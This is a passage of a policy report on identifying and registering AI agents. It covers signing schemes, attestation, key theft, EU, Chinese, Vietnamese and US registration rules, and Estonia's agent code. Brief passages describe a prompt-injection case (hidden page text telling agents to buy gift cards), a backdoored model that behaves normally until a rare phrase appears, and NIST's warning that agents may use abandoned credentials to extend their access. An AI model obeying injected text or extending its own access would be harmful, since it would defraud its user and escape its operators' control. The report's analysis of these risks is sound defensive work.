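Meunier and Major build on the same system. Their identifier is the web address where the agent's operator publishes its public keys, and the shop can use the address's certificate to check that the keys came from there. The operator can replace a key without losing its identity, because the address stays the same. The address doesn't have to identify an individual agent, though. If Anthropic signed every customer's requests with one key, the shop would know that Anthropic's service sent the order but would need further signed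 information to learn which instance was involved.

*Decentralised identifiers* don't require an authority. An agent generates a pair of keys and derives its identifier from the public one, so whoever has the private key can prove control of the identifier. As Ramil and colleagues explain, the identifier points to a document, often stored on a blockchain, that contains the agent's public keys. A newly generated identifier gives the shop no information about its owner. To provide some, the agent can present a *verifiable credential*, a signed statement from an issuer such as a bank or a model auditor. The shop must decide which issuers to trust.

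These methods may coexist. In February, Pauly (2026) asked an IETF working group whether to adopt a draft with four ways to supply a signer's key. The key could come with the request under a pseudonym, from a published list, through a chain of certificates, or in a token that delegates authority.

### Standards at the end of 2026

NIST's work on agent identity was still at the stage of principles. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, NIST asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to tie its identity to a human's. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, NIST considered building on existing standards in the paper, including OAuth and OpenID Connect. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect,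 responded to a separate NIST request for information on AI agent security and described the infrastructure that agents rely on as "still maturing in its use and deployment".

In August, NIST argued that organisations could already give agents short-lived, narrowly limited tokens, although the standards would have to evolve. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three colleagues (2026), set out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledged that current technology does not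 fully meet every principle. It had not yet published its practice guide, which would include working examples from the laboratory.

Signed web requests were further along. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) became a working-group document on 1 September, so the group had adopted Meunier and Major's proposal but could still change it. Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare and Google, and some services already send signatures in an older form of the protocol. The design is voluntary and, in their words, "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". An agent with a bad record can abandon its address and set up another.

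Payment companies have reason to go further because they must settle disputes about who ordered what. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses signed web requests so that merchants can recognise approved shopping agents. A month earlier, Google had announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed "mandates" record what the user asked the agent to buy and which basket the user approved. These mandates are closer to the delegation token in the router example than a signature on the request alone would be.

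Governments are also involved through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that 54 governments backed the focus group on human and agent identity that the ITU launched in July. It also reports that the ITU's work items on agent security grew from eight to 25 in a year, and notes that a standard cannot determine who must follow it or what happens to those who don't.

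### The model, its instructions and its behaviour

A valid signature on the router order shows that somebody with the right key signed it, and the delegation token shows that the user gave permission. Neither shows which model chose the router. A deployer could register an assistant that runs on Claude 6.1 and later replace the model with a cheaper or malicious one without changing the key or the identifier.

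One way to make an ID harder to forge is to include a fingerprint of the model. The simplest kind is a hash of the weights, which changes if anyone alters a single weight. But a deployer can present the hash of one model while running another. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme for this weakness, since it lists the hash only as a description and relies on an outside issuer to confirm it. Someone who compromised the issuer could make it approve a swapped model.

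*Hardware attestation* can provide evidence of what software is running. A special processor computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the hash covers the model's weights, the shop can compare it with the published hash of the approved model instead of taking the deployer's word. The shop must still trust the manufacturer and the chip. In 2018, researchers used the Foreshadow attack to extract an attestation key from Intel's SGX, a widely used system of this kind, which let them sign false reports. A security chip that only stores an agent's key provides less assurance, because it prevents the key from being copied but will sign for any program that has access to the chip.

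Ramil and colleagues leave such hardware out of their scheme so that it can run on a wide range of machines. They rely instead on behavioural measurements, and offer a formal proof that these detect tampering under stated assumptions. The assumptions matter in practice because an honest update also changes how an agent behaves, and a malicious model might behave normally except when it encounters a rare phrase. Behavioural fingerprints are therefore better at catching a careless substitution than one designed to avoid detection.

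Even perfect attestation would not show that the assistant was following its user's instructions. A product page might contain hidden text that tells visiting agents to buy gift cards, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The right model, with unaltered weights and a valid key, could follow that text and sign the order. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could search the agent's conversation for such attacks and add a certificate to its ID, but the third party would then see everything the user had told the assistant. The limits in the delegation token offer some protection without exposing the conversation. A shop that enforces a permission to buy one router will refuse an order for gift cards, regardless of why the assistant placed it, but will not detect that a seller's page misled the assistant into buying a poor router.

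### Stolen keys

Someone who steals the assistant's private key can pass every signature check in the router example. The risk is greatest when keys remain valid for months. According to @IT, NIST warned in its August post that long-lived keys and tokens end up unencrypted in configuration files and logs, and that agents may find abandoned credentials and use them to extend their access. NIST also warned against giving an agent the user's password, because nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent acted.

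After a key is stolen, the operator has to make every shop stop accepting it. Meunier and Major define no way to revoke a key. The operator can delete it from its published list, but each shop keeps accepting the key until the shop's stored copy of the list expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in their example. They say the only faster remedy is to give signatures short lifetimes. This works against someone who has copied a signature, but a thief with the key can keep making new ones.

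A shop that asks an identity provider about every order would learn of a revocation sooner, but each order would take longer and sales would fail whenever the provider was offline. Those drawbacks are worth accepting for a bank that executes transfers, whereas a website that serves public pages can tolerate a stolen key for a day. Chan and colleagues want everyone who can read an ID to be able to see that it has been compromised. Investigators would also need a record of when the theft happened to tell the household's orders from the thief's.

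### Tracking and selective disclosure

An identifier that lets investigators link an agent's actions also lets companies link them. If the assistant shows the same ID to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a dating service, the three could combine their records, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people across websites. Even if the ID doesn't contain the user's name, Chan and colleagues note that the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify its user. A deployer's list of users and their IDs could also attract hackers, or a government that wants to know who runs a particular agent. Companies might also use IDs to rank users and refuse service to those whose agents resemble troublesome ones.

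Meunier and Major advise that a key should represent a company or a role, such as a news aggregator, not an individual. They also advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary. Following this advice protects users but makes it harder for a shop to get information about an agent's past, which is a large part of what Chan and colleagues want IDs to provide.

*Selective disclosure* reduces the conflict. The issuer of a credential can sign a list of digests, one for each fact, each mixed with a random number so that nobody can guess the fact behind it. The assistant then reveals only the facts the shop needs, and the shop checks them against the signed digests. The assistant could prove that a bank had verified its user without giving the user's name or date of birth. South and colleagues see this as a main advantage of verifiable credentials over OpenID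 Connect, where a central provider may be able to log where people use their tokens. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested support for revocation, and credentials would need extra work to match it at scale.

Shops can still track a user whose name is hidden if the assistant presents the same signature or identifier at every shop. To prevent this, the assistant could use a different identifier for each shop, while the deployer kept a private record linking them and disclosed it only under a court order. That would stop shops from tracking the user, but it would also stop them from warning one another about a fraudulent agent. The protection is slight for some purchases, such as the router, because the shop needs a delivery address.

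## Registers of AI systems that laws already require

Signing schemes for agents are mostly voluntary, but several governments already require companies to register themselves or their AI products, or to put an identifier in what those products generate. These rules apply mainly to companies and their products, so they would tell little to someone who starts with copy 5012's connection to the contractor's network.

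### Who registers in the EU database

Registration under the AI Act depends on what a system is for. Annex III lists eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control, and names uses in each that lawmakers consider a high risk to people's health, safety or rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, a provider must currently register itself and the system in an EU-wide database before it sells a system for one of these uses or first puts it into service. A representative in the EU can do this for a foreign company.

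A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants files one entry for it, however many employers buy it. The duty to register as a deployer covers only public bodies and those acting for them. A city council that uses the program to hire clerks must therefore register, select the program in the database and record its use, while a supermarket that uses it to hire cashiers files nothing.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists what each of them must file and keep up to date. The program's provider gives:

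- its name, address and contact details;
- the program's trade name, purpose and current status, such as "on the market" or "recalled";
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works;
- the EU countries where it is available;
- the instructions for use and the declaration that it conforms to the Act, with details of any outside body's certificate.

The council gives its own details, a link to the provider's entry, and a summary of its assessment of how the program could affect people's fundamental rights. It also summarises any separate assessment that data protection law required.

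A provider must also supply any "additional unambiguous reference" that allows people to identify and trace the system. This could be the provider's own version or serial number, but Annex VIII doesn't prescribe a format or require the database to issue a number. For an outsider, the web address of the entry may be the most useful identifier, since the council has to cite it. The Act requires a unique EU-wide number only for trials of high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on sale. That number is assigned to the trial, and the system does not have to show it to anyone it deals with.

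Most of the database is meant to be public. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, the information must be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher could count every registered hiring program without opening each entry. Only the Commission and the authorities that supervise products on the market can see entries for trials, unless the provider agrees to publish them.

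A rejected applicant could use the database to find out who made the program, what it is supposed to do, and that the council uses it. She could not look up the supermarket, or find out which run of the program had ranked her application or what that run had done with it.

Agents have no separate category, but the European Commission says that the rules for AI systems apply to them, so an agent that a company sells for ranking applicants needs an entry in the database. The household's assistant does not need one, because improving an internet connection is not an Annex III use. The telephone scam's agents would not appear in the database either if the scammer built them from an ordinary voice assistant. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act cites an estimate, made when the Commission was preparing its proposal, that the Act would place no requirements on 85% of AI systems.

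### Police, migration and critical infrastructure

Providers and public authorities must also register high-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control, but in a non-public section that only the Commission and designated national supervisory authorities can access. This section also covers biometric systems, such as face recognition, when police or border authorities use them.

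These entries contain less information than public ones. A company that sells face-recognition software to the police gives its name, the product's purpose and status, and the countries where it is available. It leaves out the description of the data and how the system works, the certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The police force registers its use but omits both impact assessments. Even the supervisors therefore have to look outside the database to learn how the software works and how the force judged its effects on people's rights.

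Police have an obvious reason to keep some methods secret, since a suspect who knew which cameras could recognise him might avoid them. But keeping information from the public does not seem to justify shorter entries for supervisors.

Providers of AI systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure register them at national level instead of in the EU database. These systems include software that prevents accidents in road traffic, digital networks, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The EU database's public-access rule does not extend to national registers, and Article 49 does not specify what those registers must contain or who may read them. A company that sells the same safety software for electricity grids in several countries may therefore face different registration rules in each.

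### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider conclude that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it does only minor work, such as performing a narrow procedural task or improving something a person has already done. A program that removes duplicate job applications might qualify, unless it also profiles the applicants.

The provider makes this judgment itself, and it has a financial reason to decide that its system is not high-risk, because high-risk systems must meet much more expensive requirements. The Act originally required providers that claimed the exemption to register anyway, so that anyone could see who had claimed it and on what grounds.

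In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU rules. In slides for the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, the Commission called the change proportionate and balanced, arguing that it would reduce companies' costs while strong safeguards remained. The EU's data protection authorities advised against the change in January 2026, arguing that providers would be tempted to claim the exemption without good reason.

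Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register AI systems that providers consider not to be high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, describes registration of these systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider a system not to be high-risk or list the countries where it is available, but they must still name the condition they rely on for that classification.

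The maker of the duplicate-removal program would enter "narrow procedural task" or the equivalent, and the public would see that claim without the reasoning behind it. The provider must still write the reasoning down before selling the program, and national authorities can ask for it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the change as a relaxation of the duty. The change saves the provider very little work, since it has to write the assessment anyway. The loss to outsiders is greater, because a journalist looking for weak claims could have compared the summaries and now has to guess which claims to ask the regulator about.

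The amendment also failed to update the rule for non-public entries, which still refers to the deleted list of countries. The rule therefore requires providers of police systems to file an item that no longer exists.

### Whether the duty already applies

Published accounts give two different dates for the start of registration, and both have a basis in the Act's text. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49* page gives the same date. Lewis Silkin reports that the obligations for Annex III systems were moved from that date to 2 December 2027.

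The 2026 regulation postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but not Section 5, which contains Article 49. Article 49 therefore began to apply in August 2026, along with most of the Act.

But Article 49 has little effect without the postponed sections. It covers high-risk systems and systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3). Section 1 contains both the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk and the Article 6(3) exemption. Section 3 contains the separate provisions that require providers and public deployers to comply with Article 49.

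Under a transitional rule, if a high-risk system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its provider only if the system's design later changes significantly. The rule's wording is imprecise because it refers to the date on which the whole chapter applies, but the chapter's sections have different dates. The regulation's preamble makes clear that the rule is meant to let providers keep selling an unchanged design without taking on new obligations.

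The best reading is that Article 49 is formally in force but nobody has to register an Annex III system until 2 December 2027. The Commission's guidance on the Act fits this reading. It says the obligations for Annex III systems start in December 2027 and lists registration among the provider's duties, but it gives no separate date for Article 49. A cautious company could register early with little downside.

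Because of the delay, a hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay out of the database for as long as its design remains the same. If the program is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The database will therefore start with the newest products, and some of the most widely used older ones may be missing for years.

### Whether the database is running

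The European Commission has built a website for the database, but it shows little sign of being a working register. In late August 2026, its *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* page still had the heading "POC", which usually stands for "proof of concept", and the same letters were in its web address. The page calls the site the official database and says it gives a comprehensive view of AI systems across the EU. The view can't yet be comprehensive if providers have until December 2027 to register.

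The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database explain how registration should work. A company first registers as a provider and proves its identity with documents that vary by country. It then completes an online form for each system and supplies the declaration of conformity and instructions for use. A provider of a biometric system also needs a certificate from an outside assessor.

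The identity check should make it hard to register under another company's name. The Commission mentions no similar check on the description of the system, so the public would mostly be reading what the provider chose to write.

### Fines under the AI Act

A provider that fails to register a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower figure, and the 2026 regulation extends this to somewhat larger firms, which it calls small mid-caps. Giving authorities incorrect information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. These maximums apply to a wide range of breaches, and authorities would be unlikely to impose one for a missing entry alone.

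A provider that exempts its system from the high-risk requirements may still fail to register it. Article 99 of the Act, which sets the fines, does not list that failure among the breaches subject to the €15 million limit, so national penalty rules have to cover it. Authorities can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the high-risk requirements.

The Commission's AI Office has broader powers over the systems it supervises, which include most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring agent built on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise it. The office can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision, including those that Article 99 doesn't list. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies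 with a decision, which is more useful than a single fine for getting a company to fill in a blank form.

### China's filing numbers

China has the most developed filing system. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, including news feeds, short-video apps and many online shops. A company must file within ten working days of launching such a service. The filing includes the company's name, the type of algorithm, where it is used and an assessment of its risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, then issues a filing number for the service, which the company must display on its website or app with a link to the public information.

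The regulator's first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In January 2023 China extended the duty to "deep synthesis", which covers software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. The lists have since grown to thousands of entries.

Chatbots and other generative AI services that are open to the public face a stricter procedure under measures that took effect in August 2023. Officials also call this procedure filing, but it works more like a licence because the company must pass a security assessment before launch. The company submits information about its training data, lists of blocked keywords and sets of test questions, which officials use to check, among other things, that the model refuses politically forbidden requests. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model only has to register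 the app with the provincial office and display the underlying model's name and number.

China's Cyberspace Administration counted 302 approved generative AI services at the end of 2024, along with 105 registered apps. The number of approved services had passed 700 by the end of 2025. Services that companies use only internally are exempt, so the total covers only public products and is a poor measure of how many AI systems are running in the country.

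A company that ignores the algorithm-filing rules can receive a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend updates to the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. The fine is trivial for a large company, which has more to lose from being unable to offer the service. The regulator can also have an unapproved chatbot removed from app stores.

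If a Chinese chatbot made the scam calls, the police could use its filing number to identify the company and the product. Every user sees the same number, so the police would still need the company's records to find the scammer. The number is also displayed on a screen for people to read, and the filing rules don't require the chatbot to send it to a telephone service or sign it.

### Vietnam's notification duty

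Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and providers classify their own systems. Before a medium- or high-risk system goes into use, the provider must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of the classification through a national online portal. The law also provides for a national database of AI systems.

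Vietnam's notification requirement covers more than the EU's list of uses, because a system can count as medium-risk if people may not realise that they are dealing with an AI or looking at something an AI made. An ordinary customer-service chatbot might therefore need a notification in Vietnam but no entry in the EU database. Self-classification is a problem in both systems, but a bigger one in Vietnam. A provider that considers its system low-risk has no duty to notify, so the ministry may never learn of the cases in which the provider was wrong. The EU kept registration for exempted systems to prevent this.

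Providers of systems already in use have a year from March 2026 to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. Breaches can lead to administrative penalties, criminal prosecution in serious cases, and compensation for victims. Government decrees supply the details. As in the EU, a notification describes a product, and the copies that customers run do not get their own entries.

### New York and California

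New York's RAISE Act will require some AI developers to register with the state from 1 January 2027, when it takes effect. The Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies to companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. They will have to file a statement identifying the company and its owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

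The rest of the Act concerns safety. Developers must publish how they manage the risk of catastrophes and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for later ones. The office can use registration to identify which companies must report to it. Probably only a handful qualify, and their names are already well known, so the filing will be more useful for establishing who owns them and whom to contact. A start-up that builds a dangerous agent on one of their models would not have to register.

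California requires an identifier in the output itself. Its AI Transparency Act covers generative systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. Providers of these systems must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio they create. As far as technically feasible, the mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a "unique identifier". Legislators moved the act's starting date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

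The provider must also offer a free tool that lets anyone check a file for the mark. If it licenses the system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the marking on, and the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately.

Of these rules, California's comes closest to tracing a particular act. If the scammer's voice came from a large public voice generator, a recording of the call might show which system made it and when, if the mark survived the phone line. The provider could then search its records for the user. But the law does not require providers to keep records that link the identifier to a user, and the public checking tool is not allowed to reveal personal information. Text is exempt, so if an agent defrauded people by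 email, its emails would carry no mark.

### What each law records

If all these laws had applied to the household's assistant, investigators might have found an entry for Anthropic and perhaps another for its agent product, but all eighteen Claudes would have shared those entries.

| Law | What it registers or marks | Who is responsible | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A product for a listed high-risk use, and public bodies' use of it | Provider; public deployer | Trade name and the provider's own reference |
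| China's algorithm and generative AI rules | An algorithm or a public service | The company offering it | Official filing number, displayed to users |
| Vietnam's AI law | A medium- or high-risk product | Provider | The provider's notification to the ministry |
| New York's RAISE Act | A company that develops the largest models | Developer | The company's name |
| California's AI Transparency Act | An image, video or sound recording | Provider of a large generative system | Unique identifier hidden in the file |

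## Plans to register individual AI agents

Estonia's government wants people to be able to register a code for the AI agent that acts for them. China has published a technical standard that includes identity codes for agents. In the US Senate, Mark Warner has introduced a bill under which companies would register with a federal agency so that their agents could use the largest online platforms.

| | Who issues the code | Is it voluntary? | What a service must do | Who is liable |
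|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | The state, to a private individual | Yes | Nothing, whether or not the agent has a code | Unsettled |
| China's interconnection standard | Unclear from press reports | Probably | Unclear from press reports | Existing law decides |
| US AI AGENT Act (a bill) | The Federal Trade Commission registers the agent's provider | Yes, but a provider needs it for guaranteed access | A large platform must normally admit a registered provider's agent and may refuse an unregistered one's | The provider, if it breaches its duties; the bill has no rule for other losses |

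### Estonia's agent code

Estonian residents use a personal identification code, with an ID card or phone, to sign in to banks and government services. In early summer 2026, the advisory council Eesti.ai proposed that Estonia become the first country to give such codes to AI agents, and Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved the plan in June. According to The News International's *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities* (2026), the plan is meant to give agents limited powers, because people now often have to give them complete access to their accounts and files. Michal's office also wanted to make clear who was ultimately responsible for an agent's actions, according to Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity*.

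The Euronews headline *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) was premature, since Estonia had neither a law nor a technical design for the codes. The lawyer Sten Tikerpe later complained in *TI-agentidele "isikukoodide" andmise eelnõu on täiesti toores* that within hours some foreign outlets had turned the idea into headlines verging on science fiction.

The plan addresses a real problem. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes an e-resident, a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity, who uses Claude to deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts. He only occasionally enters a code in Smart-ID, the phone app that confirms his identity. If Claude works inside a session he opened with Smart-ID, the tax authority may be unable to tell which steps he took himself.

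In October, the economics ministry sent a bill to the other ministries and gave them ten days to respond. The government had first intended to let both people and companies register agents, and to let one person register several. By the time the bill was sent, the plan allowed only private individuals to register agents, and only one each. Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, said the government would see how this worked before deciding what to do next.

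Vahtras also dropped the idea that an agent would have its own identity. She described the agent code as an additional code that people register for themselves, so that a service can tell them apart from the machine acting for them. The code is therefore more like a second signature for the person than a number for the agent. If the household with the slow internet connection were Estonian, its user could register one code for the assistant, but the seventeen copies would have to share it or have none. An investigator who found the code in a log could identify the user, but not which copy had acted.

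The one-agent limit is also awkward for someone who uses one company's agent for taxes and another's for shopping. If the code belongs to the person, both agents might be able to use it, but then it would not show which one had filed a false tax return. Tikerpe found that the October draft did not explain how the code would be linked to the agent.

### How the central lookup would work

Vahtras's plan is for a central database showing which agent acts for whom. When the e-resident's agent signed in to the tax authority, it would present its agent code and proof of its permission to act. The tax authority would look up the code, find the e-resident's name, and record that his agent had filed the return.

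According to Tikerpe, the October draft did not provide for most of this. It called the code a "digital identity" and defined it as a permanent, unique identifier with which software can plan or carry out acts for a person. But the information it listed for the database was only about the person who registered or cancelled the identity, such as their name, personal code and any limits on their legal capacity. The list left out the identifier, although the ministry assumed in its explanatory memorandum that the database would contain it.

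The draft also gave services no right to consult the database. Tikerpe argues that the ministry can't fix this later in the database's detailed rules, because only a law can grant that right. He also objects that the draft gave the entries no legal force. Even with access, a bank could not rely on a match as proof that the agent was acting for that customer. If the bank let the agent make a payment and the match turned out to be wrong, the bank would bear the risk. Tikerpe asks why any service would then give an agent more rights than an ordinary visitor.

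A lookup without legal force could still be useful when little is at stake. A library might want to know which loan renewals came from agents, and a wrong entry would do it little harm. An error would matter much more with a tax return, which Vahtras lists among the tasks people already give to agents.

### The critics and the minister's replies

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent the ministry eleven pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its existing form. Arne Ansper, its development manager, told ERR News that registering agents achieves nothing unless they also get a means of authentication or signing as secure as the ID card or Smart-ID. If agents had weaker security and people gave them all their permissions, an attacker could target the agents instead of the ID card.

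Ansper also objected that the ministry had written the law before anyone had designed the technology. Vahtras replied that the legal and technical groups were working in parallel, and that she had given priority to the law because legislation often holds up innovation. She said that registration would not oblige users or service providers to do anything, and that the government could abandon the plan without harm if the technical group found that giving agents their own means of authentication was impossible or would cost too much.

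This is a fair answer to the complaint about timing, since an unused law does little harm, but it does not address Ansper's warning about security if people do use the code. The plan is harmless as long as services treat the code as a label, but once a bank accepts it as permission to move money, the code needs the protection Ansper asks for, which the October draft did not provide.

The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL) supported the general direction but not the bill. Its president, Ats Albre, was mainly concerned about liability. He said the bill does not make clear enough who is responsible for what when a business owner asks an agent to send data to the national statistics office. ITL wants the person to remain responsible. Albre compared the agent to a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner has to answer for it when it spreads a dog's mess around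 the house.

The bill's wording makes this harder to settle. Tikerpe points out that acting "for" a person differs legally from acting "in the name of" that person. Someone who signs a contract in your name, with your permission, binds you to it, while someone who does a job for you may not. The draft's definition used "for", but the explanatory memorandum at one point described the digital identity as able to conclude contracts.

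By the 22 October deadline, the Government Office had approved the bill but no ministry had. ERR's *Eksperdid peavad ohtlikuks riigi plaani registreerida AI-agente* reports objections from two other authorities. The Competition Authority wanted an assessment of the economic risks of creating the codes and offering them to e-residents, and the Data Protection Inspectorate wanted an assessment of the risks to personal data. Tikerpe adds that the ministry skipped the policy paper that normally comes before a bill, citing urgency. Vahtras called the cost to the state minimal, but according to Tikerpe the bill's documents gave no figure for it. They also did not specify how much people would pay to register.

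### The bill in November and December

The government approved the bill on 12 November, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026). The stated aim was still to show whether a person or an agent had acted, and to link the agent's acts to a particular person. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) describes the bill as an amendment to the Public Information Act. Tikerpe's criticisms concern the October draft, which Vahtras had promised to revise, so some may not apply to the approved version.

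The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, still has to pass the bill, which normally takes three readings. Vahtras wanted the law in place by the end of the year, but the parliamentary calendar makes that difficult. ERR News' *Opposition stalls 2027 budget and climate law debates* reports that the Riigikogu had only two sitting weeks left in 2026 after its next recess, and that opposition members were blocking the agendas of two committees. They were trying to stall the budget and the climate law, not the agent code, but with so little time the government is likely to put its budget first. Estonia holds a parliamentary election in March 2027, and bills lapse if they are unfinished when the outgoing parliament's term ends.

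### China's standard for connecting agents

China's plan is a technical standard called "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection", which the State Administration for Market Regulation released in 2026. The Turkish outlet A News, citing the *South China Morning Post* and the state broadcaster CCTV, calls it China's first national standard for connecting agents. It is meant to let agents on different companies' platforms interact securely. Its seven parts cover matters such as the overall architecture, how to create identity codes and how agents use tools. According to CCTV, the standard is intended to create a unified system for managing the identities of all AI agents.

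The standard is probably voluntary, although "all" makes the system sound compulsory. Chinese national standards are normally either mandatory (prefix GB) or recommended (GB/T), with a further class for guidance documents (GB/Z). Chinese law reserves mandatory standards for matters such as health, safety, national security and the environment. A News does not give this standard's class, which only the official designation can confirm, but it says companies could use standardised components, spend less on development and launch products sooner. These are typical aims of a recommended standard.

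A recommended standard still becomes binding when a law or contract refers to it, and a large platform could require every agent that connects to follow it. China's internet regulator already issues filing numbers for algorithms and chatbots, so it could later make the agent codes a condition of filing, though there is no sign yet that it has done so.

The codes could fill a gap left by the filing numbers, which are meant for people to read. A standard for connecting agents has to produce something that software can exchange. If the household's assistant and the GPT-7 service had both presented codes when they started working together, each company's records could show which agent its own had worked with. How much an investigator could learn from those records depends on who issues the codes and whether each code refers to a product, one customer's agent or a single instance, details that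 the press reports don't include.

A technical standard also does not normally specify who pays for damage. If a Chinese agent with a valid code defrauded someone, the victim would have to rely on ordinary civil and criminal law, with the code as evidence.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, after publishing a discussion draft on 29 June. The bill is mainly about consumer protection and competition.

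The bill would give people a right to appoint an AI agent to act for them on large platforms. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of an Amazon customer who could choose an agent to manage her purchases. If she used Amazon's assistant, Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure it acted in her interests. Goodman compares the right of access to a 1968 decision that made American telephone monopolies let customers connect their own equipment to the network.

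According to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*, the June draft covered platforms that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the previous twelve. These included social media, online shops, personal finance and AI services. Amazon would therefore have to let the household's assistant buy a router, but a small electronics shop could refuse.

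The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would run the register. A provider would have to register before its agents could use the platforms' special interface. If Anthropic registered, for instance, the entry would cover the company, and households using its assistant would file nothing. NIST would select or write the standards for recognising a particular agent. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, these standards would let a platform verify an agent's identity, its registration and the permission its user had given it.

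Under the June draft, the FTC could let providers register by declaring that they met the requirements. The FTC or an independent certification body would evaluate the declaration within 180 days, so a dishonest provider could apparently use the interface for months before anyone checked its claims. A certified provider would be presumed to be complying, but the FTC or a customer could challenge that presumption with evidence.

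A platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, had repeatedly enabled fraud, or kept acting after the user withdrew permission. It could also set its own security requirements if it published them and filed them with the FTC. If it refused an agent under those requirements, it would have to give its reasons to the provider and the FTC. The provider could fix the problem or appeal, and the FTC could order the platform to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary. A shop in Estonia that ignored an agent code would face none of these consequences.

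### What registered agents would owe their users

In return for access, the provider would accept duties like those of a lawyer or financial adviser. Its agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense or act against the user's instructions and reasonable expectations. The agent could use personal data only for its assigned task, so the provider could not sell the fact that the household was shopping for a router. Biometric Update notes that users could not sign away these protections, even by accepting terms of service.

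Under the draft, the assistant also could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission. If the user agreed, the second agent would owe the user the same duties. To have the GPT-7 service place the order, the assistant would have had to ask the user first.

Agents would have to keep real-time records of what they did and show them to the user on request. This would help someone whose agent had overspent. The records would be less useful to police investigating the user, because the June draft made an exception for records that the user had told the agent to delete, and a fraudster could give that instruction at the start.

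The FTC could remove a provider that breached its duties from the register. It could also seek civil penalties, possibly for each user affected, which could become very large for a popular agent. But the bill does not say who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake and the provider has not breached its duties. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The user, the hotel, the booking platform and the agent's provider could each argue that another should pay. The bill also does not say when an agent can legally bind its user, which is close to the question ITL raised in Estonia.

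Goodman doubts that even providers that want to control their agents can do so fully. If she is right, no provider could promise that its agent would always comply with a duty of loyalty, so the duty would work partly as an incentive to test agents and limit their powers.

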